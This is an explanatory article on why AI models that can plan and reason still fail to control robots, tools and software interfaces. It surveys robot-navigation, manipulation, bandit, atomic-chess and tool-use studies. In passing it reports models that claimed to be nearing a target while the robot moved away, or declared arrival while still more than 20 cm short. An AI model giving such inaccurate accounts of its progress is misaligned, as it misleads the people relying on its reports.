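# Why AI models that know the world can still fail to control an unfamiliar body, tool or interface

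## Knowledge, interfaces and control

General-purpose AI models learn mostly from text and images, and the best can describe a room, explain how a robot arm works and write a sensible plan for clearing a table. Researchers have connected these models to robot arms, legged robots, simulated bodies and software tools to test whether they can also carry out their plans. Often they cannot, or they succeed with one body and set of commands but fail with another.

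A model can easily describe how to walk a robot to a door: turn until the door comes into view, walk towards it, and stop in front of it. To carry out those steps, the model must also know where the robot's body is and which way it faces, what each available command does to that body, and whether the last command worked.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. They placed the robot about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, facing away from it, and told the models to find the table and come within a metre of it. The models followed the right procedure, turning the robot until the table appeared and then setting off, but many stopped short. Older models veered off course, and some reported getting nearer while the robot was moving further away. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the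 table's reflection in a glass door and charged at the glass, and the experimenters had to stop the robot. These results come from a handful of runs and don't establish a failure rate, although models also stopped short in simulation.

### The control loop

Engineers describe this situation as a loop. At any moment the body and its surroundings are in some state *s*, which includes the robot's position and heading, the angles of its joints, where the door is and whether it is locked. The model never receives *s* itself, so engineers call the state hidden. What the model receives is an observation *o*, such as a camera image, which reveals part of *s*. It then issues an action *a*, and the world moves to a next state:

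s' = f(s, a)

Here *f* stands for everything the machinery and the physics do with the command. A new observation follows and the loop starts again. Because *f* depends on *s* as well as on *a*, the same command can have different effects at different moments. The model has no direct access to *s* or *f*, so it works from an estimate of *s* and a guess at *f*.

The interface connects a model to what it controls through the observations the model receives and the commands it can give. The commands an interface accepts make up its action space, which may consist of motor torques, gripper positions, key presses or function calls. An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, sensors and size. Bodies differ in their degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways they can move. Of the robots Berman and colleagues used, a Franka Panda arm has 7, the Go2 has 12 and the Unitree G1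 humanoid has 29.

A policy is any rule or trained network that maps observations to actions, so a model that chooses actions as a task unfolds is a policy. A lower-level controller usually turns the policy's targets, such as a gripper position 5 cm to the left, into motor commands. One reason for this division is speed. Berman and colleagues estimated that driving a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could produce one every few seconds.

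A vision-language model (VLM) is a general model that takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA), usually built from a VLM, is trained further on robot data to turn images and an instruction into robot motions. Under direct control, the model itself chooses each low-level action, with no program or trained policy in between. For the Go2, those actions were motor torques, but *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term when the model sets target positions for the gripper and a controller drives the motors. Two scores for "direct control" can therefore come from very different tasks.

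A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and feedback. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a single vision-language model plans the task, proposes short moves such as a 12-millimetre step forward, monitors for problems and checks the outcome, while ordinary code converts each move into motion for the particular robot arm. The system is closed loop, meaning that it corrects each action using what it observed after the previous one. An open-loop system follows a plan fixed in advance. The model also worked zero-shot, meaning that it had no specific training or examples for the tasks.

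### Four links from knowledge to action

Competent action requires four things: general knowledge of the world, an estimate of the present state, a map from commands to effects, and correction by feedback. Each can fail while the others are sound. Suppose a robot is 6 m from a door and its interface accepts the command walk(n), which moves it forward n strides of half a metre. The right command is walk(12), but a fault in any one of the four can leave the robot 3 m short.

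| Faulty link | What goes wrong | Command | Where the robot stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | The model takes "go to the door" to mean coming within 3 m of it | walk(6) | 3 m short |
| State estimate | The model judges the door to be 3 m away | walk(6) | 3 m short |
| Map from commands to effects | The model assumes strides of one metre | walk(6) | 3 m short |
| Correction by feedback | A chair blocks the robot halfway and the model does not look again | walk(12) | 3 m short |

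The table describes a single command. If the model can check the result and issue further commands, it can correct some of the faults, though not a misunderstood goal. For example, if a model assumes one-metre strides but checks the remaining distance after each command, that distance falls from 6 m to 3 m, then 1.5 m, then 0.75 m. In general, if each command covers a fraction *k* of the distance the model intended, the distance left after *n* commands is 6(1 − *k*)ⁿ metres. This shrinks as long as *k* lies between 0 and 2, so the robot can arrive even with a badly inaccurate map. But if each command moves the body the intended distance in the wrong direction (*k* = −1), every correction doubles the error until the model revises the map.

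Real systems show the same separations. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a simulated arm and asked them to build a T-shape from three equal blocks, with two side by side on top of the third. All six worked out that they should turn the bottom block by 45 degrees to provide more contact area. But the task tolerates only about 8 mm of error in placing the upper blocks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts and the other five models each succeeded in between zero and four, a difference that general knowledge plainly does not explain.

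*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs by having them steer a simulated human body through furnished houses to find an object and walk up to it. Errors in the state estimate were the main source of failure. In 68% of the episodes where a model had the target in view and acknowledged it, the body failed to reach it and stop. In 30% of those failures, the model declared arrival while the body was more than 20 cm away.

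The map from commands to effects can be awkward even when the documentation is good. In Hu and colleagues' interface, the command that shifts the gripper along *x* uses axes fixed to the robot, while the command that rotates it about *x* uses axes fixed to the gripper. These axes align only when the gripper points straight down. Once it tilts, the same rotation command turns it in a different direction, so what a model learned about the command while the gripper pointed down no longer holds. This is an ordinary example of *f* depending on *s*. To deal with it, Hu and colleagues told the model to display the rotation axes before every turn.

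Du and colleagues examined individual actions by GPT-6 Astra across 12 sets of manipulation tasks. In 9.5% of the grasping failures, the model went on lifting or carrying after the gripper had lost the object. About half of the successful episodes also contained at least one failed action, so a model that could not use feedback to notice and correct its errors would presumably have failed many of those episodes.

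### From Moravec's paradox to SayCan

The contrast between reasoning and movement is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that sensing and moving draw on a billion years of evolution, and abstract thought on perhaps less than 100,000 years, so the older skills feel effortless to people but are hard to rebuild in machines.

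Moravec's paradox is a weak guide to what AI will find hard. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are bound to suggest that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012, and that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics for the same reason. His objection seems right, and the robot results of 2026 support it. The paradox also doesn't help identify which part of the path from knowledge to action fails.

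An influential early attempt to join the parts came in 2022. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, started from the fact that a language model knows a great deal about kitchens and nothing about the kitchen in front of the robot. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner where there is none. Their system, SayCan, restricted the model to a list of short skills that the robot had learned, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". For each skill it multiplied two numbers:

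score = p(skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(skill succeeds, given the current state)

SayCan scored each skill by multiplying two numbers. The first came from the language model, and the second from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate from the camera image how likely the skill was to succeed. In an invented example, someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The value function gives picking up the sponge 0.1, because there is none in view, and finding one 0.9. The scores are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. With the language model's numbers alone, it would have tried to pick up a sponge that wasn't there. SayCan then added the chosen skill to the language model's prompt and repeated the calculation until the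 highest-scoring option was "done".

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so the move reduced execution far more than planning. When the team removed the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was steepest, from 64% to 18%, on the 11 instructions that tested whether the plan suited the current state of the robot and the room. When the team instead removed the language model and gave whole instructions directly to the trained policy, the policy completed none of them.

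Of the four links, the language model provided general knowledge, and the value function compressed the state estimate and the map from commands to effects into a single probability. Feedback was limited because, although the value function assessed the scene when the system chose its next skill, the language model received no report of whether the last skill had worked. A failed grasp could therefore go unnoticed.

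Several approaches have since replaced SayCan's fixed set of skills. Hu and colleagues describe VLAs that produce motions themselves, layered systems in which a VLM hands subtasks to a VLA, and "code as policies", where a language model writes a program that runs the robot. In the newest approach, a general model chooses the robot's movements as it goes, so it must judge from images what SayCan's value functions used to estimate. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, used this way zero-shot, had substantially outperformed two models built for robot control in a comparison by Du and colleagues. Those two models were also tested without the task-specific training they normally receive.

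### What a failed task leaves open

All four robots in the table above end up in the same place. Someone who records only whether the robot reached the door would score them identically and not learn which fault to fix. With a real body, the model may also choose well but the controller execute badly. Siyao and colleagues designed *HumanCLAW* around this problem. The VLM picks a short skill every half second, such as a turn by a given angle, and separate software performs it reliably, so the body doesn't lose its balance. Walls can still block the body, and it can still knock over furniture. Most of the remaining failures then come from the model's decisions, although Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that a coarser or finer set of skills would move the line between deciding and executing.

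Li and colleagues instead tested the judgements separately, using 240 questions about robot scenes. GPT-6 Astra scored 60% on picking the right kind of next action, 76.25% on judging whether the last action had made progress, and 82.5% on judging whether a step was complete. The three kinds of question had different sets of possible answers, so the scores do not show how the three abilities compare in difficulty. The questions were also about still scenes, and a model can state the right choice but fail to make it when acting (the knowing-doing gap).

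Du and colleagues instead had the acting model write down its intention with every command. They then used GPT-6 Astra as a judge and gave it the goal, the intention and images from before and after the action. On 264 failed actions, the judge named the same type of failure as human annotators 80.68% of the time. When the researchers withheld the intention, agreement fell to 25%, and the judge marked most actions as impossible to assess. The judge needed the intention because different failures can look the same. A gripper that stops just above a cup may have fallen short on its way down, missed its alignment or failed to grasp.

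A failure through one interface is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Berman and colleagues had Claude Mythos Preview move an arm on ten kitchen tasks, and it succeeded in 6% of attempts. Success rose to 32% when they added a small cursor that the model could move over the gripper's camera image to find out what object lay at a point and how far away it was. The cursor supplied information about the scene that the model had been failing to extract from the image, but no new general knowledge about plates or stoves. The earlier score measured the whole chain, so a failure at this one step had lowered it. Researchers call the difference between a model's test result and what the same model can do with better means the elicitation gap.

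The same caution applies to *HumanCLAW*. Its models received a first-person image and a text history, but no sense of touch and no report of where their limbs were. One model kept walking its legs into a low obstacle. This could be because it couldn't keep track of its body, or equally because the interface never reported the contact. Siyao and colleagues leave both explanations open.

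## Knowing the right answer and choosing the wrong action

Models sometimes pick actions that contradict what they have just worked out, even when the task requires no motor skill. When a robot stops short of a door, the cause may be a poor camera image, a slow controller or a misleading command. Board games, gambling problems and software tools remove most of these possible causes, because the model reads its situation as text and picks a move or a function call.

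Researchers measure this knowing-doing gap as the difference between how often a model states the right choice and how often it acts on that choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical case as a model that can write down the correct algorithm but cannot execute it. Researchers therefore need evidence of what the model knew as well as a record of what it did. They get that evidence from the model's written reasoning, its answers to separate questions about the same situation, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations.

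Comparing how often a model states the right move with how often it plays the right move can hide failures to act on what it knows. Suppose a model states the right move in 80 of 100 positions and also plays the right move in 80. The rates are equal, but the model may have played ten wrong moves after stating the right one and ten right moves after stating a wrong one. A more informative measure is how often the model plays a wrong move after stating the right one.

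### Bandit problems

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player faces several buttons that pay random rewards with different averages. The player must divide a limited number of presses between buttons that have paid well and buttons it knows little about. A well-known strategy, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score and presses the highest. In a common version,

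score(a) = average reward from a + √(2 ln t / n(a))

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n(a)* is how many of them went to button *a*. In an invented example, a player has pressed red eight times for an average of 0.5 and blue twice for an average of 0.3. Red scores 1.26 and blue 1.82, because the player knows less about blue. A green button that nobody has pressed has an unlimited score, so UCB presses green first.

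In 64 games of 50 presses each, the team asked Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations gave the right button 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the "greedy" button 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

The team defines the greedy button as the one with the highest score among those the model has already pressed, so any button with a higher score must be one it has never pressed. Each of these errors was therefore a failure to try a new button, and a single untried button could produce the same error dozens of times in a game. When the team had the model press every button at the start, it came close to UCB's performance. The model does sometimes fail to act on what it has calculated, but this looks more like a specific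 failure to explore than a general inability to act on a calculation.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2, rewarding them for the payoffs that followed from their own reasoning. After training, both versions earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. The 2B version also tried more of the buttons, and its average return at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap. They base this on better play and more exploration in the two smaller models, whereas the 87% and 21% figures come from the 27B model.

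### Rejecting a move and then playing it

Atomic chess uses the board, pieces and notation of ordinary chess, but a capture also removes the capturing piece and every piece other than a pawn on the surrounding squares. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Although the models' instructions included the atomic rule word for word, their moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much as the moves they chose in the same positions under ordinary rules.

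In some of the reasoning traces, the model applied the new rule correctly, found that a move was bad and submitted it anyway. Co and Konuganti call this "unpropagated refutation". In a constructed example, White has a queen on d1 and a knight on c4, and Black has an undefended knight on d5.

1. The model considers taking the black knight with the queen, which in ordinary chess wins a knight for nothing.
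2. It applies the atomic rule. The capture would blow up the white queen, the black knight and also the white knight on c4, which stands next to d5.
3. It adds up the result, a queen and a knight lost for one knight, and rejects the move.
4. It should now compare the remaining moves and submit the best of them.
5. It submits the capture.

Everything up to the third step is correct. The model knows the rule and has worked out what it implies for this move, so more instruction about atomic chess would not obviously help.

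The loss ratio covers every kind of bad move, including miscalculation, so it does not show how often this happens. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti do describe it as the dominant failure in combining the rule with the choice of a move. The ratio also applies to positions they selected as traps, and mistakes may simply do more damage in atomic chess, since one capture beside a king can end the game.

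A smaller model showed the same behaviour in a simpler setting. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose that direction.

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose, to see when its preference settled. The median settling point was about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had almost always settled before it, typically about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) earlier. If larger models behave similarly, a refutation could appear in the text after the choice is effectively made. But the reasoning still affected the model's action. When the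 researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the action followed the inserted text.

### Knowing when to use a tool

With software tools, the right action depends partly on the model's own abilities. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary for a model on a given question if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without the tool. They tested four small open-weight models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and on 817 factual questions with a search tool.

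The decision to call the tool did not match the need for it in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. These figures include both missed calls and unnecessary ones. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 2,085 problems and called it for only 526 of them. Qwen3-8B rarely missed a necessary call, but it called the calculator for 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone. Unnecessary calls waste time but do not necessarily lead to wrong answers.

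Cheng and colleagues then trained a probe to predict from the models' activations whether a tool was necessary. In the two models they traced in detail, most mismatches occurred when the probe's prediction was correct but the model did the opposite. They also used the probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it detected a need and blocking the call otherwise. This cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 41.58% to 9.42% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.49% to 19.92% on factual questions.

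The model therefore contained information good enough to improve its decisions, but it is a stretch to say that it knew it needed the tool. The probe may partly have picked up how hard a problem looks, since a long multiplication looks harder than a short addition. That would also explain why the probe helped less with factual questions. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar pattern in games with hidden information. Acting optimally on the beliefs they decoded from the models' activations would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. Writing those beliefs into the prompt gave them more influence over the models' actions but did not consistently raise payoffs.

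### Diagnosing a problem and responding to it

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tried to distinguish misreading a situation from reading it correctly but failing to act on it. In their simulation, a model manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six conditions, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, are hidden from the model. Each week it sees noisy symptoms of these conditions, places an order and explains in writing what it believes is happening. A second model checks which problems the explanation names.

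Deb and Krishnan compared each model's costs with two reference policies. The lower one tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores the symptoms. The upper one calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the same observations the model receives, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action on a short list. The skill score is

skill = (cost of lower policy − cost of model) / (cost of lower policy − cost of upper policy)

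In one run the lower policy cost $9,101, the upper policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model's skill was the $562 it saved relative to the lower policy divided by the $2,169 difference between the two policies, or 0.26. A model with negative skill would have saved money by ignoring the symptoms. The table gives the results over 50 simulated histories, completed in July 2026.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Skill |
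| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 |

All four models detected problems about equally well, and the two that detected them fastest performed worst. Each model ran only once per history, but the differences in skill are too large for that to matter much.

The models failed in opposite ways. In one history, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port, ran out of stock and then declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way, even though the same congestion was holding them up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing its freight rates for four weeks, flying in stock and ordering 80 more units, although it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit. It was still paying for these measures after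 the canal reopened.

Neither model rejected an action and then took it. Claude gave a bad reason for not ordering and acted on it. *STOCKTAKE* therefore measures something broader than the atomic chess study does, namely how far models that can name a problem fall short of handling it well, and part of that shortfall comes from not knowing the right response. The upper policy also had the advantage of using the true probabilities with which problems begin and end, while the models had only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan disclose this and still attribute the failures mainly to control, which seems right as long as "control" includes knowing what to order.

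Models can also fail earlier, by not working out whether an action is possible. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 16,592 text-based tasks. For example, an agent told to clear a workbench finds a mug it can lift, a 50 kg cable spool that is too heavy for it and a stain it can remove only with a cloth. The instruction mentions none of these limits. All but the smallest models succeeded on roughly 85–96% of tasks when the instruction spelled out the action and 29–53% of the hardest tasks, which combined tools, object properties and cooperation.

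The lower range makes the general problem look worse than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 91.0% of the tasks where it had to realise that a job needed a second agent and 89.9% of those where it had to find a tool. It succeeded in only 55.7% of those where it had to compare properties such as weight, and 53.0% of the hardest tasks. A model that fails to notice that a spool is too heavy is missing a relevant fact, so these scores do not measure the knowing-doing gap.

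### Why the action departs from the answer

One explanation is that old habits override the stated rule. Atomic chess fits this well, since Co and Konuganti saw the effect only after selecting positions where the ordinary habit is wrong. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, they report that performance collapsed when they removed the rule from the instructions, and that more reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it. So the models do use the rule, but the old habit still influences their moves. In ordinary chess, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that the quality of models' moves fell as relevant earlier examples became sparser, which also suggests that models rely heavily on familiar patterns.

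Habit explains the other results less well, because they would require several conflicting habits. Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often but the search tool too rarely, and the models in *STOCKTAKE* both under-reacted and over-reacted to problems they had correctly identified.

Perhaps training rewarded models more for good text than for good action. The reinforcement learning results support this, as does another experiment by Schmied and colleagues, in which a small Gemma2 model trained on examples of UCB play did about as well as UCB itself. But even if training on actions helps, a lack of it may not have caused the original failure. Such training also improves some skills much more than others. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B, its success at following direct commands rose from 0.6% to 76.3%, but its success at recognising that a task needed a second agent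 rose only from 1.5% to 5.5%. Developers were also training models extensively on multi-step tasks with tools by the time GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, yet both models still fell into the atomic chess traps.

The third possibility is that the knowledge was never coherent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If two routes lead to the same street corner, a model that has learned the city should allow the same onward turns after either. They trained one model on turn-by-turn records of 12.6 million New York taxi rides, and it predicted the next turn with high accuracy (*Large Language Models*, 2024). But the street map implied by its predictions looked little like the real one and, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), included streets with physically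 impossible orientations.

Later work found similar flaws in other subjects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a model trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths well, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess-trained models with move sequences designed to expose errors, and one of the most common errors was trying to move a piece that could not move. These are specialised models trained on one kind of sequence, so they show only that a model can predict accurately despite having a faulty picture of the world. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers more direct evidence about general language models. It asked models to produce an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, then asked them separately whether the example was correct. Every model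 sometimes contradicted itself.

Incoherence could explain why a model that recites a rule misapplies it in a new case. It does not easily explain the constructed chess failure above, where the model correctly applies the rule to the move it then plays.

### Whether a correct answer shows knowledge

A sceptic could object that a correct answer is too weak a test of knowledge, so there is no gap between knowledge and action to explain. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. Someone can recite the rules and maxims of chess and still play badly, and Ryle argued that skilled action does not consist of consulting them first. On this view, a model that describes the right move but plays another has the first kind of knowledge but not the second.

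The objection is convincing for some of the evidence. Naming port congestion does not show that a model knows how to place orders during it, and a probe's reading of the model's activations is even weaker evidence of that knowledge. The objection is less convincing when the model has worked out the right choice in the specific case, as in the bandit and chess studies.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran a stricter test in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. For 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, web browsing and similar tasks, they asked models for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate model, chose a wrong action in about 12% of situations, and in 85% of those cases it had answered every factual question correctly. That share is high because the model answered every question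 correctly in 94% of all situations. Reading the situation correctly still helped, since the model chose a wrong action 10.5% of the time when it had every fact right and 30% of the time when it had at least one wrong.

When a model gets the facts right but acts wrongly, this shows a failure to decide only if those facts determine the right action. Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore generated situations where they did. Some of the faster models they tested, which pick an option without writing out any reasoning, could read every fact and choose perfectly when given only the facts. When these models had to do both from the full history, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding their own factual answers to the input recovered 15 to 28 points. When ordinary code chose the action from those answers, accuracy reached 96–100%. In these situations, the models' knowledge was coherent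 enough to determine the right action, but they failed to combine the facts to choose it.

In the more realistic situations, supplying correct facts raised accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two of the systems. On a set of simulated household tasks, telling a model called JEV its next sub-goal raised accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that in such situations these models often lack the next sub-goal rather than another fact.

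## How the level of control changes success

In the text-based tests, a model acted by naming a move or calling a function, and software carried out the rest. With a robot, the interface's designers choose how much of the control the model handles. They can have it set the torque on every motor, or let it send "walk forward" to a controller that handles the walking. A model that looks helpless at one level of control can look competent at another.

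### The ladder of control

| Level of control | What the model must supply | What the interface supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motor torques | The turning force at every joint, many times a second | Sensor readings |
| Gripper motions | The gripper's next position and orientation, and whether to open or close it | Conversion into joint movements |
| Programs the model writes | A rule, in code, that turns observations into commands | Fast repeated execution, and any functions the code may call |
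| Policies the model trains | A reward that defines success, a training environment and a network design | A learning algorithm, a simulator and computing time |
| Commands to a pretrained policy | A direction and speed, or an instruction in words | Balance, walking or grasping, learned in advance |

A four-legged robot with 12 joints takes two seconds to walk one metre at half a metre per second. At the lowest level of control, the model has to set the torque on every joint 83 times a second. That adds up to about 2,000 values, and the right value at each moment depends on how the body has just moved. At the highest level, the model sends one velocity command and stops the robot two seconds later.

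These levels of control are only roughly ordered because they can be combined. A program can set torques, or it can call a ready-made function that picks up a cup. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for physical systems, places SayCan's step-by-step choice from a fixed menu at one end of a spectrum and model-written programs at the other. A program selects actions while it runs, and it still exists afterwards, so the model can find and change a faulty line, then reuse the program.

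*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared control by joint angles with control by gripper positions, using a single model, GPT-6 Astra, on 20 simulated tabletop tasks with three attempts each. When the model had to produce the arm's joint angles unaided, it succeeded in 20.0% of attempts. When it could use inverse kinematics, the standard calculation of the joint angles that bring a gripper to a chosen position, it succeeded in 43.3%. It also succeeded in 43.3% when it gave gripper positions and the interface did the conversion. When free to choose, the model mostly worked from gripper positions by writing code for the calculation, and produced joint angles directly in only about 30% of cases.

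The model also did better when it named a target a few frames ahead and software filled in the movement (58.3%) than when it specified every frame itself (40.0%). Wu and colleagues conclude that its skill lies mainly in judging where the gripper should go. They add that the lower scores may be partly due to difficulty writing out long lists of numbers.

### "Claude plays robotics" by interface

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba across the full range of control levels. They used four interfaces: direct control, writing a controller in Python, training a policy by reinforcement learning, and commanding a pretrained policy. The tests included the Go2, the G1 humanoid, the Panda arm and three toy problems. Two of the toy problems, balancing a pendulum and driving a one-legged hopper, were standard exercises. The team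 invented the third, a pinball-like game called TwinFlipper, so that it could not have been in any model's training data.

Most pairings of model and test had 35 trials. Those with the arm had 200, from 40 kitchen tasks with five starting arrangements each, and those with the navigation tests had 100. Every model received the same prompt for a given interface.

When models used direct control or wrote code for the toy problems and legged robots, the team paused the simulator while the model prepared its next action, because current models respond far too slowly to keep a body upright. Those scores estimate what the models could do if they were fast enough. The arm ran without pauses because it is bolted to a table and can't fall over while it waits.

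When Claude Opus 4.6 controlled the Go2's motors directly, it could keep the robot balanced but could not stand it up. Writing a Python controller worked better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all balanced the robot this way for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers of similar quality, although they were far behind when setting the torques directly. With code, a model works out the rule for correcting a tilt once, and the computer then applies it at every step.

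Only a few models ever balanced the robot robustly on the first attempt, before the team reset it for another try. When the starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got the robot to its feet. No model ever got the G1 humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, though newer models were better at keeping it upright when it started out standing.

To control the arm, the models sent gripper motions and received camera images and force readings after each one. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview scoring highest at 11 successes in 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks. The interface controlled the joints, but the models still had to judge three-dimensional positions from flat images. They were weak at this, and the study's orientation aids partly compensated.

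Training a policy is a higher level of control than writing a controller, yet nearly every model did worse at it on the toy problems. GPT-5.4 was an exception on TwinFlipper, where only it consistently trained a competent player. For the legged robots, each model had up to four hours and a graphics processor, and controlled the reward, the training environment and the network. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies, but none of these stood the humanoid up either. The interface supplied the learning algorithm, but the model still had to design and run its own experiments, and a badly chosen reward could waste most of the session.

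Models gained the most when they could command a pretrained policy. When a policy handled the Go2's walking, the models only had to send speeds and directions, and they could attempt mazes, searches and obstacle courses. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven such tasks. Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40 whether it used no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget or its maximum setting, so extra reasoning helped it much less than a higher level of control did. On the arm, every model succeeded much more often with access to a pretrained VLA than with direct control, though none did as well as the VLA alone.

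Berman and colleagues conclude that a robotics score depends as much on the body and the interface as on the model. Their results support this only weakly, because the tasks changed along with the interface, and standing up is a different problem from crossing a maze. The arm and balancing tests are better evidence because each used the same task at more than one level of control, and both show large differences in success between levels. Within months, newer models did much better at controlling an arm directly in Hu and colleagues' *VIA*.

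### Eight tiers of robot programming

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied one level of control, in which the model writes programs, and varied the functions those programs could call. It tested twelve models on seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, re-stacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials in every tier.

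| Tier | Functions | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | High-level | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | Positions estimated from camera data |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | As in S2 |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | As in S2 |
| M1 | High-level | As in S2, plus printed output and error messages after each program |
| M2 | High-level | As in M1, plus the current camera image |
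| M3 | High-level | As in M1, plus a written description of what changed in the scene |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | As in M3 |

In the S tiers (single-turn), the model writes one program and can't revise it. In the M tiers (multi-turn), it can write another program in response to the result, but the objects stay as the last program left them.

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. At S4, the best models succeeded a little over 30% of the time, while human-written programs using the same functions succeeded in 88.5% of trials.

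The human figure is a demanding standard because seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote the programs and debugged them until they worked reliably. This took less than a day for the simple tasks, but two to three weeks each for peg insertion and the handover. The models had a single try, so the gap between humans and models reflects time spent as well as skill. The human figure also seems to leave out re-stacking. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) lists the human success rate on every task, and the rates average 88.5% without re-stacking and 82.6% with it.

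### Lifting a cube at two levels

With the high-level functions, a program to lift a red cube can be five lines long:

```
position, orientation = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(position, orientation, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(position + [0, 0, 0.2], orientation)
```

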